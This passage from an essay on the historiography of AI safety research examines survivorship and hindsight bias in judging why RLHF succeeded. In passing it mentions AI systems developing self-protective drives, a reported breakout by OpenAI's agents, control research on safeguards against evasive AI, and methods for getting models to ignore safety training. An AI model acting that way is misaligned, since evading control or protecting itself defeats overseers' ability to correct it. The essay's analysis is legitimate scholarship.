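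Dahl has no data on people's first ideas and offers this only as a possible explanation. The clean test would give human researchers the same sets of earlier works and collect their ideas before anyone develops or rejects them. Dahl also suggests sampling the "idea graveyard" of rejected submissions, abandoned drafts and unfunded proposals. The instructions to the models could also be part of the explanation. They cast the model as a scientist skilled at synthesising existing literature, and a person asked to play that role might also propose ideas that bridge earlier works.

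Historians of safety research can easily end up comparing ideas at different stages of development. The record of RLHF includes finished papers and working products, while many of its rivals survive only as proposals. If RLHF looks like the better idea, that is partly because people spent years improving it.

Inverse-probability weighting is a standard statistical correction for filters like this. Each surviving case also represents similar cases that disappeared, so it is counted as 1 divided by its chance of surviving. If one idea in ten of a certain type reaches publication, each published example counts as ten ideas.

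Suppose that a group of researchers had 200 ideas, of which 150 were bridging ideas, and published 26 of them:

| Type of idea | Ideas | Chance of publication | Published | Weight | Published × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | 150 | 4% | 6 | 25 | 150 |
| Other | 50 | 40% | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |

Only 23% of the published papers contain bridging ideas, but weighting recovers the true figure of 75%.

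The correction works here because the example gives the chances of publication, which nobody has observed in Dahl's case. If bridging ideas had the same 40% chance of publication as the others, the same 26 papers would imply that 23% of the original ideas were bridging ones. If their chance were 1%, the share would be 92%. Collecting more papers wouldn't settle the question, because a larger sample would still include only ideas that were published.

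Knowing the chances of publication wouldn't solve everything either. With a weight of 25, one extra bridging paper adds 25 ideas to the estimate, so luck matters a great deal. The six published bridging ideas were presumably also better than the 144 unpublished ones, which makes them a poor guide to the rest. And any type of work with no chance of publication, such as results that MIRI was determined never to release, would have no published examples to weight.

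### Counting the papers

A historian could avoid some of these problems by starting from a complete list of papers instead of a list of famous ones. In 2026 a group of researchers made such a list for three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by title and abstract, and it labelled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as safety papers. The number rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even without that year's NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The conferences also grew, so safety's share rose less steeply, from 0.3% to 8.3%.

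This list includes obscure papers, but only ones that reviewers accepted. The three conferences accept 20% to 30% of submissions. If safety papers were accepted at about the same rate, the 2,328 papers came from roughly 7,800 to 11,600 submissions, though some of those would be resubmissions of the same paper. This estimate uses inverse-probability weighting with the same weight for every paper, so it raises the total without changing the mix of topics.

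The list is badly skewed toward interpretability. It has 657 papers on that topic but only 9 on control, which covers safeguards meant to work even if an AI system tries to get around them. It has 5 on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to study it. The list's compilers note that much safety research appears in preprints, workshops, reports and blog posts, which they did not count. A historian who compared the well-known work on control with these nine papers would conclude that research on control almost never fails.

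Some of the shortage may come from the labels, since the model had to put each paper under one of 17 topics. A paper on control could have ended up among the 53 on monitoring.

The list also covers a different group of people from the one most histories describe. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the compilers tracked. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers whose full text they could get had such a link. Histories of the AI safety community naturally feature people with these links. Comparing those people with the 16% base rate would make the links look like a strong predictor of success, but only because the historian took the successes from one group and the base rate from another.

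The annual review of safety research represents the community's work better because it includes blog posts. Its 2025 edition also has a "Graveyard" for inactive research agendas. But Arb Research, which produces the review, says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody could already write up as a paper.

Shares can mislead even when the list of papers is good. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a study of how safety research treats racial harm, classified papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Agent foundations stayed roughly the same size at these conferences, with about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, calculated from Silva's percentages. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total grew from 34 to 1,282. Silva writes that agent foundations almost disappeared, but also marks the 2020 shares as unstable.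 One agent foundations paper more or less that year would have moved its share by about three percentage points.

Conference papers also don't show how much work people were doing on agent foundations elsewhere. MIRI named Cartesian frames, a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents, one of its two most interesting pieces of public work in 2020. It came out as a series of online posts, so a count of conference papers would miss it.

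### How soon papers drop out of sight

A paper can also pass peer review and still be forgotten within a few years because later authors stop citing it. Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers a year on reward models and found that 62.2% of their citations went to work less than two years old, compared with 46.8% in papers on evaluation metrics, which do a similar job to reward models. In 2025, the average cited work was 3.6 years old for reward models and 5.0 years old for metrics. The share of citations going to older work on reward models has fallen every year.

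Gehrmann takes this as further evidence that researchers are overlooking what people learned before large language models became popular, but the growth of the field may be enough to explain much of the pattern. Of the 1,329 safety papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2025, 84% came from the last two years. An author who cited these papers at random at the end of 2025 would therefore have favoured recent work even more heavily than the reward-modelling papers did. The comparison is rough, since safety covers much more than reward models and authors can cite work from before 2019.

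A historian who traces a method's origins by working backwards through citations will tend to miss older work that had no early following. The exceptions will mostly be papers that were already famous, such as the 2017 paper that popularised RLHF. When the InstructGPT paper appeared in 2022, much of the work on training translation and summarisation systems with reinforcement learning was four to six years old. That work may be missing from the references more because the field had moved on quickly than because anyone wanted to deny credit.

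## Hindsight bias, and how well success can be foreseen

A historian who recovered every abandoned project and uncited paper would still know how each one turned out, and that knowledge changes how the original decisions look. Anyone who knows that all the leading labs later adopted RLHF will struggle to read a 2017 research plan as its first readers did.

Hindsight bias, which concerns how foreseeable an outcome was, is easy to confuse with outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to people, such as whether to operate, and changed only the result. People rated the same decision more highly when the patient did well, although they knew everything the doctor had known. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and found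 the bias again.

Outcome bias and hindsight bias can push a historian in opposite directions. A historian with outcome bias might accept that nobody could have known in 2017 whether RLHF would work, but still think its developers wiser than the people who backed other methods. One with hindsight bias might think its success was obvious and so give the developers less credit for expecting it.

The curse of knowledge is broader than hindsight bias: it is the difficulty of setting aside anything one knows when judging what less informed people would think. A specialist in reinforcement learning may overestimate how much of the 2017 paper a philosopher would have understood, whether or not the method later succeeded.

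Sometimes, though, a result should change our minds. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth illustrated this in a 1974 report with an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The first four draws give two reds and two blues, and the fifth gives a blue. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, the chance of drawing blue rises from 50% on the fifth draw to 4/7, or about 57%, on the sixth.

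So it is right to raise the estimate, but only for the next draw. Before the fifth draw, 50% was the correct estimate. Likewise, a historian can learn from RLHF's success that learning from human feedback is more promising than people had reason to think in 2017, but that doesn't mean they should have thought so then.

### Judging the past when the ending is known

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group learned nothing about how the war ended. Four other groups each read one more sentence, which gave one of four possible endings as the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage. These are the average estimates from 100 English-speaking students, 20 in each group:

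| Ending | Estimate by students who knew no ending | Estimate by students who read that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British did win, but the false endings also seemed more likely to the people who believed them. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using two historical events and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, people who thought an ending had happened gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning of an ending roughly doubled its perceived odds, and the effect was strongest for endings that had seemed unlikely.

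The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage from one to seven. One fact was that British officers had become cautious only after some sharp defeats. In a Hebrew-speaking class, students who believed the British had won gave it 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 from those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 from those who knew no ending. The change in relevance ratings may matter more for histories than the change in probabilities, because a historian has to choose which facts to include, and the ending affects which ones seem to matter.

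Trying to ignore the ending hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened, the average rise was still 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed the answers of people who didn't know the ending, and their estimates rose by 8.7 points. Both figures were lower than the original 10.8, but chance could explain either difference. The students seemed to think that they would have foreseen the ending, and that other people would have too.

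People misremember their own predictions in the same way. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth had people estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't.

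Hassabis remembers expecting Sparrow to fail. Hindsight bias would tend to make him remember having more faith in RLHF than he did, so his memory is a little more credible. A participant's memory of having always expected RLHF to succeed deserves more suspicion, even if it is sincere.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. One succeeded, with 890 participants, and found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. The entry lists the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. The bias probably exists, but a historian shouldn't assume that it affects every judgement equally.

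### Scientific results and inventions

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, tested whether scientific results, like wars and state visits, seem predictable once people know them. Participants read how a study had been set up. Some then saw its actual result, while others considered the same result as a possibility. Those who knew the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to recur if someone repeated the study.

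In one version, people who knew the result also had to explain how the study could have come out the other way, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A later team repeated the first of the three experiments with 608 people and, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 61% of the time a random person who knew the result would find it more predictable than a random person who didn't. The bias is noticeable, but many people who know a result will still find it surprising.

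Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, found much less hindsight bias. They tested 112 online workers and then 166 students, using four psychology studies. Some participants imagined why a result might occur, others learned that it had occurred and explained it, and a third group read both the result and an explanation. They expected the last two groups to be less surprised by the result. The online workers showed a weak tendency in that direction. Among the students, those who had read the explanation were on average slightly more surprised than those who didn't know the result.

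However, everyone in these experiments had to explain an alternative result before rating their surprise. Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed the bias they were looking for. If so, the bias may be fairly easy to reduce in someone who actually works out how things could have gone differently. A history that explains only why RLHF succeeded doesn't prompt its readers to do this.

A third study looked at researchers' views of their own results. Many scientists recommend preregistration, which means recording hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data, partly as a protection against hindsight bias. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that Hartmut Blank and colleagues (2026) surveyed 351 people presenting posters at conferences. Those who had preregistered their studies found their results no more or less expected than those who hadn't. Blank and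 colleagues think psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. Another possibility is that the bias was there and preregistration did nothing to reduce it, since writing down a hypothesis doesn't necessarily stop researchers from thinking the result was bound to happen.

Patent examiners routinely face the historian's problem. They must decide whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person before anyone made it, with the finished invention in front of them. Tan (2022), in *The Road Not Taken*, argues that this is hardest in unfamiliar areas of technology, where an inventor faces many possible paths and has little existing knowledge to help choose between them. Once one path has worked, an examiner may no longer see why anyone would have preferred the others. Inventions in the least familiar areas are therefore most at risk of looking more obvious than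 they were.

Tan tests this on accepted and rejected patent applications, including cases where the examiner withdrew a finding of obviousness after the applicant objected. A withdrawal is a better sign of a mistake than an outsider's opinion, though some applicants may simply have argued well. AI safety in 2017 fits Tan's description of unfamiliar technology. A historian who thinks RLHF was the obvious choice should be able to say what was wrong with debate and iterated amplification, using only what people knew then.

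### Grading old predictions

Muehlhauser's *How prescient was the early AI safety community?* assesses the foresight of the four documents in hindsight. For each one, he asked Claude roughly "How accurate or prescient does the document seem?" and which claims were most clearly false or badly calibrated, meaning stated with too much or too little confidence. Claude then checked and corrected its own findings. Muehlhauser didn't otherwise steer the assessments, and he said he hadn't vetted them.

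By his summary, Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk, drafted in 2006, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* got the problem mostly right and the technology mostly wrong. The third document, Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain tendencies, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Claude found that some of these drives had since appeared, although the systems were not built as Omohundro expected. The last document was a 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Amodei and two others. Claude's main conclusion was that Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient person there.

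That last verdict is plausible, since someone who makes many bold claims will probably have more striking successes and errors than someone who hedges. But to judge how prescient a claim was, a grader needs to know how likely it seemed to its author and to other informed people. Documents like these mostly use words rather than numerical probabilities, so the grader has to guess both figures.

Suppose informed people in 2006 gave a claim a 10% chance and its author gave it 60%. If the claim came true, the author deserves credit for giving it six times the probability that others did. But if knowing the outcome doubles the apparent odds, as it did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, a grader in 2026 would guess that others had given it 18%, and would credit the author with just over three times their probability.

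The grader could also be too generous. An author who wrote that something "might" happen may have meant a 20% chance, but a grader who knows that it happened might read the sentence as a forecast and credit the author with 60%. Hindsight bias can therefore make a document look less impressive, by making its claims seem obvious, or more impressive, by making them seem definite. Nobody can tell from the grade alone which effect was larger.

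Hindsight can also affect which of a document's claims a grader considers central. The grader has to decide this before concluding that the document got the problem right and the technology wrong. In Fischhoff's experiment, students judged relevance differently depending on which ending they had read. A grader who knows about the breakout by OpenAI's agents that prompted the exercise may treat a passage on AI systems escaping control as the core of a document and a passage on how to program them as a detail.

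Telling the grader to be careful probably wouldn't be enough. In a later essay, *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff reports that warning people about hindsight bias has little effect. He recommends arguing against the inevitability of what happened and looking for records made at the time. Douglas Freeman, a biographer of the American general Robert E. Lee, tried not to learn about later events while working on each period. Fischhoff admired the effort but doubted that anyone could avoid knowing that Lee had surrendered at Appomattox. Claude is in a similar position, because it learned from text written long after these documents, and Muehlhauser asked it how prescient they seemed from the present.

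### Counting the misses

Asking for false claims was still a strength of Muehlhauser's prompt. *What predictions from theoretical AI Safety research have been confirmed* (freedomandutility, 2024), a post by a forum user who had been sceptical of AI safety, asked only which theoretical claims had proved correct. The user thought the answers might be a reason to take the field more seriously. Three people gave eight answers, including that humans would choose to let AI "out of the box", that intelligent systems would not automatically be moral, and that the space of possible minds is large and AIs are very strange. One of the three said that his examples were not really predictions but theoretical ideas that had influenced current work.

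None of them listed a failed prediction, because nobody had asked for one. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* describes this habit with a two-by-two table. Here, the rows would record whether anyone predicted an event and the columns whether it happened. People tend to look at the cell where both are true, such as when a psychic predicted a major event that then happened. The forum question covered only that cell. Muehlhauser's prompt also covered failed predictions, but it didn't directly cover important developments that the documents never mentioned.

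To judge the predictions in the thread, we need to know how many failed ones are missing, as with a list of successful projects. Ten correct predictions out of 12 would be remarkable if each had seemed unlikely, but ten out of 200 is what we'd expect from someone whose claims came true 5% of the time. The people in the thread may well have had a good record, but we can't tell from the thread.

### When an outcome is evidence about the reasoning

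It would be odd to conclude from all this that results should never affect our opinion of the people who predicted them. An outcome is real evidence about the reasoning behind a prediction if sound reasoning made it more likely than unsound reasoning would have. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds that the reasoning was sound, after the outcome = odds before × P(outcome | sound) / P(outcome | unsound)

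Suppose that projects based on sound reasoning succeed 30% of the time and other projects 10%. A success then triples the odds that a project's reasoning was sound. If luck matters so much that the other projects succeed 25% of the time, a success raises those odds by only a fifth. In the first case, a failure multiplies the odds by 70/90, or about 0.78, so it is fairly weak evidence of unsound reasoning.

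The same rule can be used to sort the answers in the forum thread. One contributor, Habryka, said that AI systems had become aware of their context simply through being trained as general problem solvers, and that many machine-learning researchers had disagreed with him about this between 2020 and 2022. If he remembers correctly, the two sides expected different outcomes, and what happened is evidence for his side. It is much less clear what observation would have counted against the claim that AIs are very strange.

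The fact that people let AI out of the box, as some predicted, is only weak evidence that AI is dangerous. Someone who thought AI was dangerous might have expected people to be careless with it, but someone who thought it was harmless would also have expected people to connect it to the internet.

RLHF's adoption is similarly limited evidence for its developers' ideas about safety, since a company that cared only about its product would also have had good reason to adopt it. The method's success does support their more specific belief that a system could learn a complicated goal from people's comparisons, because many things could have stopped that from working.

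### How well researchers predict results

Tests with a known answer give a better idea of how much researchers can foresee. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which had done better on most of a set of benchmarks. A pair might be two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. Each question described both methods but left out the results.

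Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five worked on each of five topics, including alignment, and 68% had published on their own topic. Together they judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. The majority view was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance.

If we pick the best researcher on each topic after seeing the answers, the score rises to 27 out of 45, or 60%. This selection is a small example of survivorship bias, since somebody in each group of five would probably beat the average by luck. Someone who interviewed only those five winners might conclude that they have good research taste.

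Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but each person's own vote counted towards that majority. Five people flipping coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time on average. Most of the researchers' agreement could therefore come from the way Wen and colleagues measured it, rather than from a shared idea of what good research looks like.

With only 45 pairs, the researchers' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 63%. The pairs were also meant to be challenging. Both methods had usually been good enough to publish or to serve as a comparison in a published paper, so no one had to tell a good idea from a hopeless one. And nine minutes with a summary is much less than researchers have when they choose their own projects. Even so, these were specialists answering factual questions about their own topics, and historians often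 write as if such questions were easy.

The results were partly predictable in principle. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it access to papers published before its cut-off date. It then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, up from about 52% before this training. On the researchers' 45 pairs, it got 29 right, or 64.4%. Its lead over the humans suggests that the descriptions contained useful clues, but the larger test is much stronger evidence of this.

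The model's accuracy was about the same when the older idea had won. This suggests it hadn't simply learned to choose whichever idea looked newer, which could have happened because authors usually report that their own new method beats the older ones. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas also did little to make the model choose them. The researchers, by contrast, were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that didn't work. Some of the model's skill carried over to a set of unpublished projects, on which it scored 63.6%.

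A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), trains much smaller models on pairs taken from public leaderboards. Both studies define success as a higher benchmark score, which does not show that an idea was adopted, much less that it made anyone safer.

### Agreeing about proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement about safety research, but it has no outcomes to check the judgements against. It asked experienced researchers which of two proposals for safety experiments they preferred. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which people reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time. Claude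 Fable 5, an Anthropic model, matched it 60% of the time.

The 77% covers cases that people felt sure about after discussing them, so agreement on a typical pair of proposals is probably lower. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that reading and discussion together took only about ten minutes per proposal. More time might have changed people's minds, but it might also have made them more confident without making them more accurate.

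With 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would often score anywhere between 40% and 60%, and Fable 5's score was just at the edge of that range. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) reports that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Models can apparently get much better at research without getting better at predicting which proposals these researchers like.

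That isn't necessarily a fault in the models. If experienced researchers share a mistaken preference, a model with better judgement would score lower for disagreeing with them. Finding out would require carrying out both proposals in each pair, which would be expensive, and it would still be unclear how to measure whether a safety result was worth having.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to a forecast. It gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models proposed the same tasks and types of method as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. For models at least, a field's general direction seems easier to predict than the specific work researchers will do.

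Experts gave the AI proposals lower marks than the 2026 papers, especially for expected success, without knowing which proposals came from AI. They gave the lowest marks to ideas that no human paper shared. *IdeaTaste* takes this as a sign that those ideas were weaker directions and not missed opportunities. The results of Wen and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because experts in their study did no better than chance at predicting which methods would work. An idea may also look unpromising partly because nobody has pursued it.

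Another test is whether peer reviewers' scores predict a paper's citations over several years. In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. Two committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, followed up on the papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere.

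Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting excellent ones. Part of this contrast could come from selection, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which leaves less variation to compare with other measures. But a historian usually studies accepted papers, and within that group the reviewers' scores did not usefully predict which ones people would remember.

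### What would happen if history ran again

Researchers might fail to predict which work will succeed because they judge its quality badly, or because success depends heavily on what happens after they judge it. If scientists cite papers that others already cite, and companies copy methods their rivals already use, a small early advantage can grow.

Pólya's urn is a simple model of this from probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, so each blue ball drawn makes the next draw more likely to be blue. The share of blue balls swings around at first, then settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

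Draws from Fischhoff and Beyth's urn reveal a proportion that is fixed but unknown, while draws from Pólya's urn create the proportion. If all proportions in the fixed urn were equally likely at the start, both urns produce any particular series of draws with the same probability. After two reds and two blues, for example, both have a 50% chance of giving a blue next, and after one more blue the chance is 57%. A person who sees only one series therefore can't tell which urn it came from.

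Restarting the draws several times would distinguish the two urns, because the fixed urn would settle at the same proportion every time and Pólya's urn at different ones. RLHF's history can't be rerun, but the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found a way to do this with pop songs. They described the experiment, known as Music Lab, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

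More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their choices gave a rough measure of each song's appeal without influence from other listeners. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

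When people could see the download counts, the most popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so. Hits also became harder to predict, because they differed from world to world. Both effects grew when the website listed songs in order of popularity. One song, "Lockdown" by 52 Metro, ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

Quality still mattered, since the songs people liked best when judging on their own rarely did very badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did very well. But a song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads. A music historian in the world where "Lockdown" won could have found plenty of reasons in the song for its success.

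Luck probably matters less for research methods than for songs, because a method that doesn't work is hard to keep using, however popular it is, and engineers can compare two methods on the same task. RLHF had to produce better chatbots for companies to keep paying for it. It is harder to know whether some other method would also have worked with the same years of engineering. In the experiment's terms, RLHF was clearly not one of the worst songs, but we can't tell from its win in one world how often it would have won in the other seven.

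### The RLHF paper in 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper that popularised RLHF, shows what its authors thought at the time that they had achieved. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of Atari games and simulated robots. The software learned from these comparisons without access to the game's score or any other programmed goal. People needed to give feedback on less than 1% of its activity, and they could teach it some new behaviours in about an hour. The researchers presented this as reducing the human effort needed for oversight enough to make it practical for the advanced systems of the time.

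NeurIPS accepted the paper that year, along with nearly 700 others. Given what Cortes and Lawrence found, its acceptance is weak evidence that anyone expected it to become one of the best-known papers in the field.

A reader in 2017 could judge whether the method saved human effort in training agents to play games and control robots. By 2023, Casper and colleagues could see the paper as the source of a standard method for chatbots. To foresee this in 2017, a reader would also have had to predict that language models would become useful to the public, and that a method based on comparing clips of a simulated robot would also work for comparing written answers.

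InstructGPT came out five years later. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* notes that people looking back tend to speed up changes that now seem inevitable. They can identify when the great landed estates of the ancient world were doomed, but overlook that the estates took two and a half centuries to disappear. Five years is short by comparison, but it was half the life of modern safety research at the time. A careful reader in 2018 or 2019 could have seen a clever technique for games and robots and, with good reason, ranked it below debate or iterated amplification for supervising very capable systems.

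## Researchers as historians of their own work

Much of what we know about why researchers chose RLHF comes from the researchers themselves, and some of it only they could have told us. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he considered using an algorithm to produce the feedback in the 2017 experiments, but Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

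But being there doesn't help as much with counterfactual questions. Christiano can report what he did, what else he considered and what he hoped for, but he can't observe what would have happened if he had worked on something else. Memoirs mix the two kinds of claim, and a reader who trusts the author's recollections may also trust their claims about what would have happened otherwise.

### How researchers rate their own work

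For *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications*, Radicchi, Weissman and Bollen (2016) emailed 19,546 researchers at three American universities, and 1,819 took part. Each researcher saw up to ten pairs of papers and chose the one in each pair that had been more influential for their own research. In 2,916 comparisons, one paper was the researcher's own and the other was among the ten most cited papers they had cited. The researcher's own paper had more citations in only 0.5% of these comparisons, but researchers chose it in 61%.

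Researchers may favor their own earlier papers mainly for reasons other than vanity. They build on those results, so the papers may have influenced them more than other people's work did, and they also know them better. But a researcher who writes the history of a field will also know their own part in it better than the rest.

When both papers were their own, people chose the more cited one 61% of the time, and nearly 75% of the time if the papers differed by at least 50 citations. For two highly cited papers by other people, the figure was only 51%. Radicchi and colleagues conclude that expert opinion agrees with citations once the preference for one's own work is removed. Alternatively, researchers may know which of their papers did well and have come to see those as the important ones.

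Co-authors tend to overestimate their share of joint work too. In a 2006 study by Eugene Caruso, Nicholas Epley and Max Bazerman, the shares co-authors claimed for themselves added up to more than 100%. If three people claim 50%, 40% and 40%, at least one is wrong, but we can't tell who from the total.

People who claim too much credit may be misjudging their contributions, or they may just want more credit. In *Self-allocation bias in performance-based cooperative decisions is driven by self-interest*, Zhang, Yong and colleagues (2026) had participants divide joint rewards between two players. Participants gave a player more when they were that player than when they were dividing the reward between two other people. The gap was largest when the other player had done all the useful work. The researchers attribute the bias to self-interest rather than a distorted view of who had performed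 well. A reward in an experiment isn't quite the same as credit for a paper, but if credit works the same way, reminding authors of what their colleagues did won't be enough to correct the bias.

*Percentage-based Author Contribution Index* proposes that co-authors agree on their percentage shares before they submit a paper, because they are in the best position to judge. The shares have to add up to 100%, and each author has to accept the others' figures. A researcher who writes a memoir doesn't need anyone else to approve their account.

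In 1984, the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay described another habit, based on how biochemists talked about a long dispute in their field. Scientists tended to attribute their own beliefs to the experimental evidence and their rivals' beliefs to things like personality or prejudice. Both sides of the argument about RLHF do some of this.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his post in January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that he had never expected simple RLHF to be enough, because human judgement is limited and a capable system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He was more interested in methods such as iterated amplification, but these also depend on expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI that way was impractical. RLHF would show that it could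 be done and give people something to improve on.

Christiano also answered the charge that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous progress. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' income, that imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good behaviour, worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered more. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not the top ten. He thought this work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

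Christiano is the best available source on his own reasons, though not a perfect one. His estimate of the size of the effect is one well-informed person's guess about what would have happened otherwise.

### The argument in the comments

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, was unconvinced. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he guessed that it affected AI progress as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. He also doubted that RLHF was bound to happen. He said that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own system for it, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

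Habryka had overlooked DeepMind, which had built Sparrow with RLHF in 2022. But Sparrow doesn't support Christiano's argument much, because Geoffrey Irving, who led its development, had previously led work on RLHF for language models at OpenAI. According to *What just happened?*, safety researchers were deeply involved in all three ChatGPT-like systems that companies developed that year.

A researcher's claim that somebody else would have done the same work can mislead even when it is true. Suppose three safety-minded teams are each about to build a chatbot with RLHF. Each can truthfully say that its own decision makes little difference, because the other two will go ahead regardless. But if all three held back, the chatbot might arrive much later. Ngo complains that the most likely "someone else" was another group of safety researchers with the same excuse. A historian who collected an honest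 memoir from every team could therefore conclude that nobody had any effect.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant, was easy for the public to use, and arrived when most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought its effect "would have been very similar" with supervised training, in which the model learns by copying examples of good dialogue.

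His evidence included a comparison of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. He thought the difference between them was real but modest. A commenter then pointed out that text-davinci-002 had apparently learned from outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Human judgements had therefore helped to train both models, so the comparison can't show how a chatbot would have done without those judgements. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models.

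The two men also argued about whether $10 billion was a plausible figure. Christiano objected that if Habryka gave this much credit to every product and decision of similar importance, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment. He later noticed that this objection was too strong, because the variances of independent causes add up, and a variance is the square of a typical deviation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each account for a swing of $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². The effects of different people's decisions therefore don't have to add up to 100%, unlike shares of credit for a joint paper.

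By the end, Habryka and Christiano were closer than they had seemed at first. Habryka said he was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of total AI investment, which made $10 billion an increase of only 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would mean at least four to eight weeks for RLHF alone.

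These numbers make it much clearer what the two disagree about. But they are still guesses, and more testimony from either man wouldn't improve them much.

### What OpenAI's experiment measured

Ngo returned to the dispute in August 2026 with *What just happened?*, which cites OpenAI's own research on InstructGPT against Christiano's claim about supervised training. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds in brackets that the larger model was given supervised training. If so, RLHF would have beaten supervised training despite a hundredfold disadvantage in size, and Christiano's claim would look very weak.

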